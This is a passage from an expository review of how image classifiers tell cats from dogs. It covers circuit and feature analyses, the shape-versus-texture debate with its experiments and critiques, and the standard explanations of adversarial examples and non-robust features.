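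The circuit matters to the wider dispute because a simpler one could also have detected heads facing either way. A single neuron could add up the evidence for eyes, snout and fur wherever they appear in its window. Mirroring the photo wouldn't change this sum, so the neuron wouldn't need separate pathways for the two directions. It would also respond to a heap of eyes and fur, but such photos are rare, so training would seldom penalise it. If networks mostly collected local patterns, one would expect to find this neuron. Olah and colleagues say they were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could learn the more elaborate arrangement. One possible reason is that detecting how a head is turned before comparing muzzles helps a network tell so many breeds apart.

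The weights show that position matters. A filter has a separate weight for each relative position, so a researcher can read off where the earlier feature must be. One pair of neurons in the circuit responds to a head together with a neck, and their weights are positive only for a head on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the area in which a head counts extends from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in another for right-facing ones, so the snouts end up at the same point in both cases.

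The network may still partly use the simpler solution. Olah and colleagues mention in a side note that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections, which bypass the left and right pathways. They don't say how much of the final activation comes from these connections.

If right-facing heads have their own pathway in the circuit, cutting that pathway should make the network worse at classifying animals that face right. Olah reports in his slides that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals. Of the evidence about the circuit, this result bears most directly on what the classifier relies on, because it connects a part of the animal to the label. His slides don't include error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

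### Seven tests, and how many the dog-head neuron has had

Olah and colleagues made their most thorough case for curve detectors, which are much simpler than detectors for animal parts. These neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds to a different angle. Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that the neurons detect curves, and say that the same tests would work for other features.

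| Test | Result for curve detectors | Use on the dog-head neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The images contain curves | Done |
| Photos with high activations | They contain curves at the expected angle | Done |
| Artificial images | Drawn curves activate the neurons, straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly | Suggested, with a 3D model of a dog's head |
| Rotating a photo | As one neuron's activation falls, that of the next in the series rises | Not reported |
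| How earlier neurons build the feature | The weights spell out a method for detecting curves | Done in outline |
| How later neurons use the feature | Detectors for circles and spirals take input from it | Not reported |
| Setting the weights by hand | The handmade version behaves much like the original | Not reported |

The last test is the most demanding because a researcher must understand the feature well enough to rebuild it. Olah describes a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers to produce working curve detectors. Nobody in the project did this for a dog's head. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests take a lot of effort for such high-level features, but they consider feature visualisation and photos together quite strong evidence already. The fur neuron that looked like a dog-head detector is a reason for caution about this evidence,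 although a second set of pictures and photos exposed the mistake.

In the slides, Olah uses feature visualisation to test whether neuron 409 in layer mixed4b detects snouts, fur found only on heads, or whole heads. The picture shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged together, so a whole head is the better reading. The arrangement in such pictures is still odd, and Olah and colleagues describe the geometry of their dog-head image as impossible, though informative.

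Even the curve detectors are harder to interpret when they respond weakly, as they usually do. A researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand for one detector, without seeing the activations. Images that strongly activated the neuron nearly always had a curve at the right angle. But when each image was weighted by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The project explained the rest as noise and faint curves that the researcher had missed. Attribution maps (heat maps of which parts of an image contributed to the activation) did show subtle curves in many of those images.

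Many of the smaller weights that feed the curve detectors also remain unexplained, and together they could have a large effect. A hundred inputs with a weight of 0.02 and an activation of 1 add 2.0 to a sum, more than a single input with a weight of 1.5 and the same activation. The handmade version offers some reassurance because it works without most of these unexplained contributions, but there is no such check for the dog-head circuit.

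The project's researchers also understood some parts of the network better than others. Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, they understood about 2,200 of the other 9,000 neurons, or one in four. Neurons for heads, ears and snouts are mostly in those later layers. The dog-head circuit starts with features that are already specific to dogs and ends at neurons for heads, some layers before the label. The researchers never traced a complete path from pixels to "cat" or "dog", and Olah says in the slides that no human understands any non-trivial neural network.

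### Whether the same features appear in other networks

The dog-head circuit is from one 2014 network, but Olah and colleagues suspect that similar features and circuits form in most vision networks, a claim they call universality. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The same four networks have neurons that detect places where fine detail meets a smooth area, which often mark the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photos of places instead of ImageNet.

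They call this evidence anecdotal. It covers low-level features, and many critics of the parts view would accept that networks detect edges and curves. It is harder to establish that two networks share a high-level feature. A detector for fur and a detector for a dog's whole body would activate similarly on most photos, so researchers who compared only the activations might wrongly conclude that two networks shared a feature.

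The networks were also trained on broad collections of photos. Olah's slides mention that some networks trained to play Atari games seem to learn few features a person would recognise. A network trained from random weights on cats and dogs alone has only one distinction to learn, and might not need a separate neuron for a left-facing head.

### Paths that reach a label

Researchers have since traced paths from early features to a class, mainly in vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the photo into patches (196 in one common design) and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. Each layer adds to these numbers, partly by combining information from different patches. Single neurons in transformers are often hard to interpret, so most of this work uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.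 Researchers then treat these entries, rather than neurons, as the candidate features.

In 2025, Kim, Kim and colleagues hand-labelled 6,600 such features from all the layers of three transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. In a blind comparison, 16 people from outside the field rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons. The features progress from colours and lines in early layers to parts and objects in later ones. One feature in the middle of the network responds to the foreheads of many animals. The transformers also have curve detectors built from line detectors, which are built from contrasts in colour, much as in InceptionV1. This considerably strengthens the case for universality in low-level features, because transformers work so differently from convolutional networks.

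To trace a path, Kim and colleagues start at the last layer and keep the features that contribute most to the class score. They then move back a layer, keep the features that contribute most to those, and repeat this to the beginning of the network. Their main example is a photo of a Granny Smith apple. The early layers mostly contribute features for the colour green. Detectors for round shapes appear by layer 6 and detectors for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combines colour and shape. It persists to the end of the network and dominates the decision.

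They also measured how much of the network's behaviour such a circuit accounts for. They replaced every feature outside the circuit with its typical value and checked what percentage of the class score remained. For a transformer trained on labels, the average was 94.1% across circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet photos, compared with 30.2% for random sets of features and 61.4% for circuits made of neurons instead of features. But removing the features in one layer reduced the activations of later features in the circuit by only about 55%, so much of what drives those later features lies outside the circuit.

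Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, describe a similar path for a school bus, from colours and textures through wheels and windows to the bus itself. They also looked for connections that hold across photos and tested them by removal. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten most important features with their average values:

| Transformer | Accuracy before | Ten random features removed | Ten most important features removed |
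|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| Trained on labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |

Removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by six points, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but the drop to 22% is far too large to dismiss. Ten features account for much less of the result in DINO, which learned without labels. Chen and colleagues also mention a path from fur texture through "four-legged animal" to "dog", but only as a hypothetical example of a circuit.

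Features in these circuits aren't always parts of the object. Kim and colleagues found three main inputs to the final feature for the class "freight car": containers, wheels and graffiti. The transformer had apparently learned to associate freight cars with graffiti. Their method can therefore find evidence against the parts view as well as for it, which makes the Granny Smith result more convincing.

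That is less true of *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), which traces the connections between a transformer's components instead of its features. The method starts with a photo, say of a zebra, and a copy in which a program has cut out the zebra and filled the gap with plausible background. It then searches for the smallest set of connections that must carry information from the original photo for the network to answer correctly, while all the others carry information from the copy. The resulting circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods and preserve the network's accuracy. But both versions of the photo have nearly the same background, so a connection that carries only background information makes almost no difference to the answer, and the method leaves it out of the circuit. The method therefore shows how evidence about the animal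 travels through the network, but not how much the network also relies on the background.

Evidence about dogs from this newer work is thinner. *SALVE* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder on a convolutional network and a transformer, and found a feature in the transformer that is specific to English springer spaniels. A heat map for one photo places the feature on the dog, but does not tie it to the ears or the coat. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed a small transformer as it learned ImageNet. At the first pass through the photos, 70 of 825 active features were specific to a single class, and by the 300th, 461 of 1,406 were. They warn that features extracted this way need not mean anything to a person. A feature for one breed could depend on the shape of its head, the pattern of its coat or both.

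The transformer studies also don't show how features are arranged in the photo, which is the kind of evidence that made the dog-head circuit persuasive. To keep their diagrams readable, Kim and colleagues average each feature over all the patches of the photo, and Chen and colleagues add up each feature's connections across the patches. A photo with an eye, a snout and some fur in the right places could therefore produce the same diagram as one with the three scattered across the frame.

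## The view that networks rely on texture and local pattern

On the texture view, networks label a cat roughly by its fur and other small patterns, and its outline counts for little. A classifier can ignore where the eyes, snout and fur are if finding them anywhere in the photo is enough to predict the label. The view rests mainly on two results from the University of Tübingen. One is a classifier that does well on ImageNet even though it cannot use how the parts of an image are arranged. The other is an experiment in which ordinary networks tended to label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Other researchers have since challenged the experiment, partly because it measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, which may not be the cue it needs for ordinary photos.

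### BagNet

To test how well a network can classify images from local evidence alone, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, which they describe in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They started from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. Each 3 by 3 filter widens the window of pixels that later activations depend on, so using fewer of them keeps the window small. Depending on the version, BagNet's window is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in a photo 224 pixels wide, so even the largest window covers only about 2% of the photo.

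BagNet computes 2,048 activations for each patch, takes a weighted sum of them for each class, and averages the sums:

score for "cat" = average over all patches of (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈f₂₀₄₈)

Here f₁ to f₂₀₄₈ are the activations for one patch, and the weights w₁ to w₂₀₄₈ are the same for every patch. The small textbook network in the first section also averages local scores, but each of its windows could contain a whole face. A BagNet patch has room for an eye or a tuft of fur, and the average doesn't depend on where the patches are in the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a classifier more evidence for "bicycle" than a photo of a bicycle.

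With 17-pixel patches, the correct class was among BagNet's five best guesses for 80.5% of ImageNet photos, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an unmodified ResNet-50. Most ImageNet photos therefore contain enough local evidence to label them. Ordinary networks could also use the arrangement of these local patterns, because their windows are large enough to capture it.

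Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that ordinary networks behave like BagNet. The best evidence came from VGG-16, an older 16-layer network. When they rebuilt photos to keep the small patterns but not the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the pictures hard to recognise. They also covered patches of a photo one at a time and then together. In BagNet, if the patches are far enough apart, the losses of evidence from covering each one add up exactly to the loss from covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks, which evidently combine distant parts of the photo more.

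BagNet's local evidence includes body parts as well as texture. For animals, Brendel and Bethge found that eyes and legs were important, and they give "the fur and eyes of a cat" as an example of what ordinary networks learn. The parts view also predicts that networks use eyes. BagNet's success is evidence that a classifier doesn't need a whole head with its parts in the right places, but it isn't evidence against detectors for the parts.

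### Elephant skin on a cat

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) set out to compare texture and shape directly. They first tested networks and people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but almost no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but the networks had been trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. A fairer test needed more natural-looking pictures with both cues.

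They made these pictures by style transfer, which works much like feature visualisation:

1. Run a photo of a cat through the network and record the activations at each position.
2. Run a close-up of elephant skin through it and record how strongly each pair of filters responds together, added up over all positions.
3. Adjust the pixels of a new image until its activations roughly match both records.

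The record for elephant skin is a table of sums called a Gram matrix. For filters i and j, with activations aᵢ(p) and aⱼ(p) at position p, the entry is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

Suppose one filter has activations 2, 0 and 1 at three positions and another has 3, 1 and 0. Their entry in the table is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 6. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both filters doesn't change this sum, so the table records which patterns occur together but not where. The record for the cat keeps positions, so the new image has the cat's contours and the elephant's surface.

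Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories. Five are animals (cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants), and the rest are vehicles, such as cars and boats, or household objects, such as clocks and knives. From 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, they made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories matched. Ten people were told that there was no right or wrong answer, then saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The networks' ImageNet labels were converted to the same 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

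The result for each person or network is its shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

InceptionV1, the network with the dog-head circuit, still gave answers that matched the texture more than twice as often as the shape. A network can evidently contain detectors for heads arranged in a particular way and still return a label that depends more on texture.

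The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither category. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report results for a ResNet-50 they trained. Its answer matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1 = 19.5%. On the other 40% of the images, its answer matched neither.

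The experiment also provides little evidence about how networks tell cats from dogs. It used five images per pairing, so only ten images combine a cat's shape with a dog's texture or the reverse. Dog fur looks far more like cat fur than elephant skin does, so networks might classify by texture less often when the shape and texture come from a cat and a dog.

### Training on repainted photos

If ImageNet can be solved with local patterns, training has little reason to go further. To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A cat might get the brushwork of a seascape, and a dog the same brushwork, so surface patterns no longer predicted the label. They then trained and tested networks on these photos. The table gives the percentage of photos for which the correct class was among the five best guesses. (The figures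 for BagNet on ordinary photos are slightly lower than Brendel and Bethge's own.)

| Network | Window | Trained and tested on ordinary photos | Trained and tested on repainted photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Whole photo | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Accuracy fell more with smaller windows, so the repainting removed much of the local evidence. Training on repainted photos raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, with no change to the network's design. This network also had the correct label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photos, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos did so for only 16.4% of repainted ones.

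Hermann and colleagues confirmed that convolutional networks have no built-in difficulty with shape. They used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. One cause of the preference for texture was a standard training step that cuts a random piece out of each photo and enlarges it. The piece may be as small as 8% of the photo, enough to show a cat's fur but not its outline. Using a central piece instead raised shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger pieces, added blur, noise and colour changes, and longer training, it reached 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

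They also considered whether ImageNet's many dog breeds lead networks to rely on texture, since breeds with similar bodies may differ mainly in their coats. The Oxford group's 2012 classifier fits this idea because its fur measurements helped far more with naming the breed than with telling cats from dogs. A network trained on just the two labels might therefore rely less on fur. But breed labels can't be the whole explanation, because Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained without class labels also followed texture in most cases.

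### Objections to the conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the design of the experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

The first objection is that the texture in these images also includes colour and pieces of contour. This is almost unavoidable for man-made objects, because Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many objects side by side, such as rows of bottles, as textures. A network that answers "bottle" may have detected the outline of a small bottle.

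The texture also fills the background, while the shape occupies only part of the frame. This matters for a network that averages evidence over positions. Suppose there are 49 positions and the cat's outline passes through 12 of them. Each of those adds 3 points for "cat", and each position covered in elephant skin adds 1 point for "elephant". If the skin fills the frame, "elephant" gets 49 points and "cat" gets 36. If the skin covers only the cat's body, say 20 positions, "elephant" gets 20 points and "cat" still gets 36. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. They filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' bias toward texture was weaker. However, they consider those images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them.

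The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons, which were simple outlines of the objects and could have drawn attention to shape. Geirhos and colleagues had asked another group to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, and this group still gave many shape answers. That shows people found it hard to ignore shape in these images, but if this group used the same screen, the icons could have influenced its answers too.

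### Which cue wins and which cue is needed

Even a perfect set of conflict images would measure only preference, meaning which cue determines the label when two cues conflict. It would not measure reliance, which is how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is missing from ordinary photos, where a cat's fur and outline both indicate a cat. Burgert and colleagues argue that a cue can determine the label of a conflict image because it is more conspicuous, even if the network does not usually depend on it.

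A simple classifier with made-up weights can prefer texture and still rely on shape. Let t be the evidence from texture and s the evidence from shape, each +1 for a cat, −1 for a dog and 0 if the cue can't be read. The classifier computes the score 3t + 2s and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive. An image with a cat's outline and clear dog fur scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the classifier follows texture whenever the two cues conflict.

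In a hypothetical set of 100 ordinary photos, the outline is always readable but the fur is sharp enough to read in only 30. Smoothing away the fur changes none of the classifier's labels, because the outline is still there. Destroying the outline leaves 30 photos with readable fur and 70 with no evidence. Guessing gets half of the 70 right, so accuracy drops to 65%. A classifier can therefore prefer texture in the conflict images and still rely on shape in ordinary photos.

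### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues altered ordinary photos so that one cue was weakened and the others mostly survived. They took 800 ImageNet photos, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- For global shape, they cut the photo into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up eyes and ears.
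- For texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the photo to grey.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photo. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows the percentage of accuracy that people and some of the networks retained.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
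|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more without local shape. A network that relied on fine fur texture alone should have stayed accurate despite the shuffling, since a small square of tabby fur keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

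The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the improvement from 28% to 62% must come from training. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. CLIP's transformer, which learned by matching photos with captions, came closest to people. Newer designs are not always better, however, as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept less than 25%.

The result for local shape challenges Brendel and Bethge less than it seems to. The squares in a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of 33-pixel windows lie entirely within one square. The rest cross a seam and contain unrelated parts of the photo. A classifier that used only 33-pixel patches and ignored their arrangement could therefore also lose most of its accuracy. What Burgert and colleagues call local shape overlaps heavily with what BagNet can detect.

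The seams do damage of their own. In a control test, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines from a shuffled photo onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on photos with the lines alone and 7% on photos that were really shuffled. Shuffling clearly adds to the damage, but the lines account for a large part of it. (They also interrupt some contours, so even this control isn't pure.)

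They also tested the Oxford pet photos, which show cats and dogs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on those photos, shuffling was again the most harmful change, while smoothing the texture had little effect. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% also lost more accuracy without local shape than without texture. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog breed, was among the classes that depended unusually heavily on texture.

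### Two revisions from 2026

The comparison between cues assumes that the alterations were equally severe, but they probably weren't. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the comparison left about half of the fine variation in a photo, whereas shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for such differences.

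They measured how much information about the category each alteration removes, without using the networks under test. A program describes every photo by a fixed set of measurements of its coarse and fine patterns. From these it computes J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. J is large when cats are similar to one another and different from dogs, cars and so on. The damage done by an alteration is

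SDI = 1 − J(altered photos) / J(original photos)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the SDI (Semantic Degradation Index) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the photo and shape by bending it along a grid, which avoids the seams that shuffling creates. They applied each distortion at many strengths and compared the two at equal SDI.

With the damage matched in this way, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less of their accuracy under blur than under bending. This suggests a stronger reliance on texture, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion. At one unmatched pair of settings, ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under bending. The five transformers generally kept more, averaging 83.6% under blur and 84.2% under bending.

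The reversal is hard to attribute to the matching alone, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. Their blur softens edges as well as fur. At the settings above, it left 79% of one measure of edge structure and 57% of another, while bending left over 80% of both measures of texture. Some of the loss under blur may therefore come from damage to shape. Equal SDI also means equal damage to one fixed set of measurements, which may not reflect the information the networks use. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on these choices.

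Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the conflict images and found many hard to read. They asked 22 people to name both categories in each image, and the people correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. They also object to limiting a network's answers to the 16 categories. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", discarding "rabbit" because it is not one of the 16 gives the network credit for a cat it did not recognise. When all 1,000 ImageNet labels were allowed, convolutional networks gave the shape's label for 4% of the images and the texture's label for 21%.

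Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass, are easy to identify by shape, and ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, by texture. For a shape image, a program draws the object's contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

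The score for each cue, its sensitivity, uses the rank r of the correct label among all the network's labels:

sensitivity = average of 1/r over the images

A network scores 1 if the correct answer is its first choice, 1/2 if it is its second and 1/100 if it is its hundredth. This score avoids a weakness of shape bias, which is 80% both for a network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures and for one that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures.

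| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

BagNet's scores are a useful check because a classifier limited to tiny patches should recognise textures and fail on shapes. ResNet-50's texture preference, calculated as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity, is 0.50, compared with 0.78 on the old conflict images.

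An even score doesn't mean that ResNet-50 relies equally on both cues in ordinary photos. The new images test how well a network recognises a class from one cue alone, and the shape and texture scores come from different classes, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. When Kim, Lee and colleagues tried less distinctive classes, the preference scores no longer gave clear results, even for networks trained to use shape. Cats and dogs share a general body plan and both have fur, so results from distinctive classes may not apply to them.

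### The same pieces in a different order

A network can score well on shape by using short stretches of contour, such as the edge of an ear, without using the arrangement of the whole animal. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed a test that requires using the arrangement. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets a point only if it labels both pictures correctly, so random guessing among the nine categories earns a point once in 81 attempts on average.

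BagNets scored near chance, while the best networks scored almost as well as people. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, and SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and text, scored 77.8%. Their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%). A cat and dog classifier built on SigLIP could therefore depend much more on the arrangement of the animal's parts than one built on the other transformer, even if the two were about equally accurate.

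Training on repainted photos greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the anagram score, so the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues obtained is weak evidence that their retrained network recognised whole animals. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, was among the better networks, scoring 61.1%. Its score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues let each patch in its middle layers draw information only from patches one or two steps away. Blocking only the nearby patches had little or no effect.

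*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides further evidence that recent transformers represent shape. In several of them, the activations still separated objects from their backgrounds when the textures were randomised. Shape information is therefore available inside these networks, though the label may not depend on it. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still mostly followed texture on a small set of new conflict images, while networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

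## The view that networks rely on patterns people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice, so the classifier must respond to something in the image that people miss. On this view, it responds partly to faint patterns that also occur in ordinary photos and help predict the label. The main evidence is an experiment in which networks trained on photos whose labels looked wrong to people still learned to classify ordinary photos. Critics have since shown that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns, and that networks trained without labels use these patterns much less.

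### The smallest change that flips a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give a photo a label of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here x is the photo, r is the change to its pixel values, f(x + r) is the network's label for the result, and l is the chosen label. The length ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. No formula gives r for a deep network, so the program uses gradients to adjust the pixels, as in feature visualisation, but here it lowers the loss for the chosen label while penalising large changes.

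They used this method to alter various photos until AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich". Over 64 photos, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Random changes to an image reduce a network's accuracy far less than changes designed to fool it. On handwritten digits, designed changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

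Many of the altered digits also changed the answers of other networks, including some with different numbers of layers and some trained on different images. This effect, called transfer, was the first sign that adversarial examples might not be accidents of a single training run.

### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that weighted sums are enough to explain the effect. They limited the change differently, allowing no pixel value to move by more than a small amount ε.

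Take a classifier that consists of a single weighted sum over a photo of 180 by 180 pixels, which has 97,200 pixel values. Put the values on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The photo scores 1.3, so the probability of "cat" is 0.79. Now move every value by one step out of 255, or about 0.0039, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by only 0.00004, but all of them push the same way:

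change in score = 97,200 × 0.0039 × 0.01 ≈ 3.8

The score drops to −2.5, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 92%. If the pixels moved up and down at random, their effects would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically change by about 0.01. More pixels make the effect larger, even if no single pixel changes more.

A deep network isn't one weighted sum, but over short distances it behaves much like one. The slope of the loss for each pixel takes the place of the weight, which gives a recipe with a single step:

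altered photo = photo + ε × sign of the slope at each pixel

The sign is +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues made InceptionV1 label a panda as a gibbon by changing pixel values by about one step out of 255. Olah and colleagues later found the dog-head circuit in the same design. Later researchers mostly use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

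The effect doesn't require a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the pixels, and it misclassified 1.6% of images. Its error rate rose to 99% when they changed the pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily.

This arithmetic explains how small changes can flip a label, but not why training produced weights that are sensitive to them. The sensitivity might be a flaw that does no harm on ordinary photos, or it might be useful because the same faint patterns distinguish real cats from real dogs.

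### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for the second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Then

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ

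A feature is useful if the first average is positive, meaning it tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. It is robust if the second average is also positive, so it still points to the correct animal after the most damaging change within the limit. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary photos, but an allowed change can make it point to the wrong animal.

Suppose a measure of ear shape averages 0.9 for cats and −0.9 for dogs, and the allowed changes can shift it by 0.1. Its usefulness is 0.9 and its robust usefulness is 0.8. A faint pixel pattern averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, but the same changes can shift it by 1.5. Its usefulness is 0.3 and its robust usefulness is −1.2.

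The faint pattern is a weak clue, but a classifier that combined a hundred such patterns would label more than 99% of photos correctly if the patterns varied independently. Ilyas and colleagues remark that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

### Dogs relabelled as cats

To find out whether real photos contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the invisible changes matched the labels:

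1. Train a network in the ordinary way on correctly labelled photos.
2. Take a photo, say of a dog, and choose a new label, say "cat".
3. Alter the photo with projected gradient descent, within a small limit, so that the network labels it "cat".
4. Store the altered photo with the label "cat". To a person, it's a photo of a dog with the wrong label.
5. Do the same for every photo in the collection.
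6. Train a new network, from random weights, on the altered photos and their new labels only.
7. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photos with their correct labels.

They did this for nine groups of ImageNet classes, including "dog" and "cat", and for CIFAR-10, a collection of photos 32 pixels wide in ten classes that also include both animals. For an ImageNet photo 224 pixels wide, the limit lets each pixel value change by about 2 steps out of 255 if the change is spread evenly.

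One version chose each new label at random. The other shifted the labels by one place in the list of classes, so that all the photos in a class got the same wrong label. For the ImageNet groups, this shift turned every dog into a "cat" and every cat into a "frog".

| Training photos | Accuracy on nine ImageNet groups | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, correct labels | 96.6% | 95.3% |
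| Altered photos, random labels | 87.9% | 63.3% |
| Altered photos, shifted labels | 64.4% | 43.7% |

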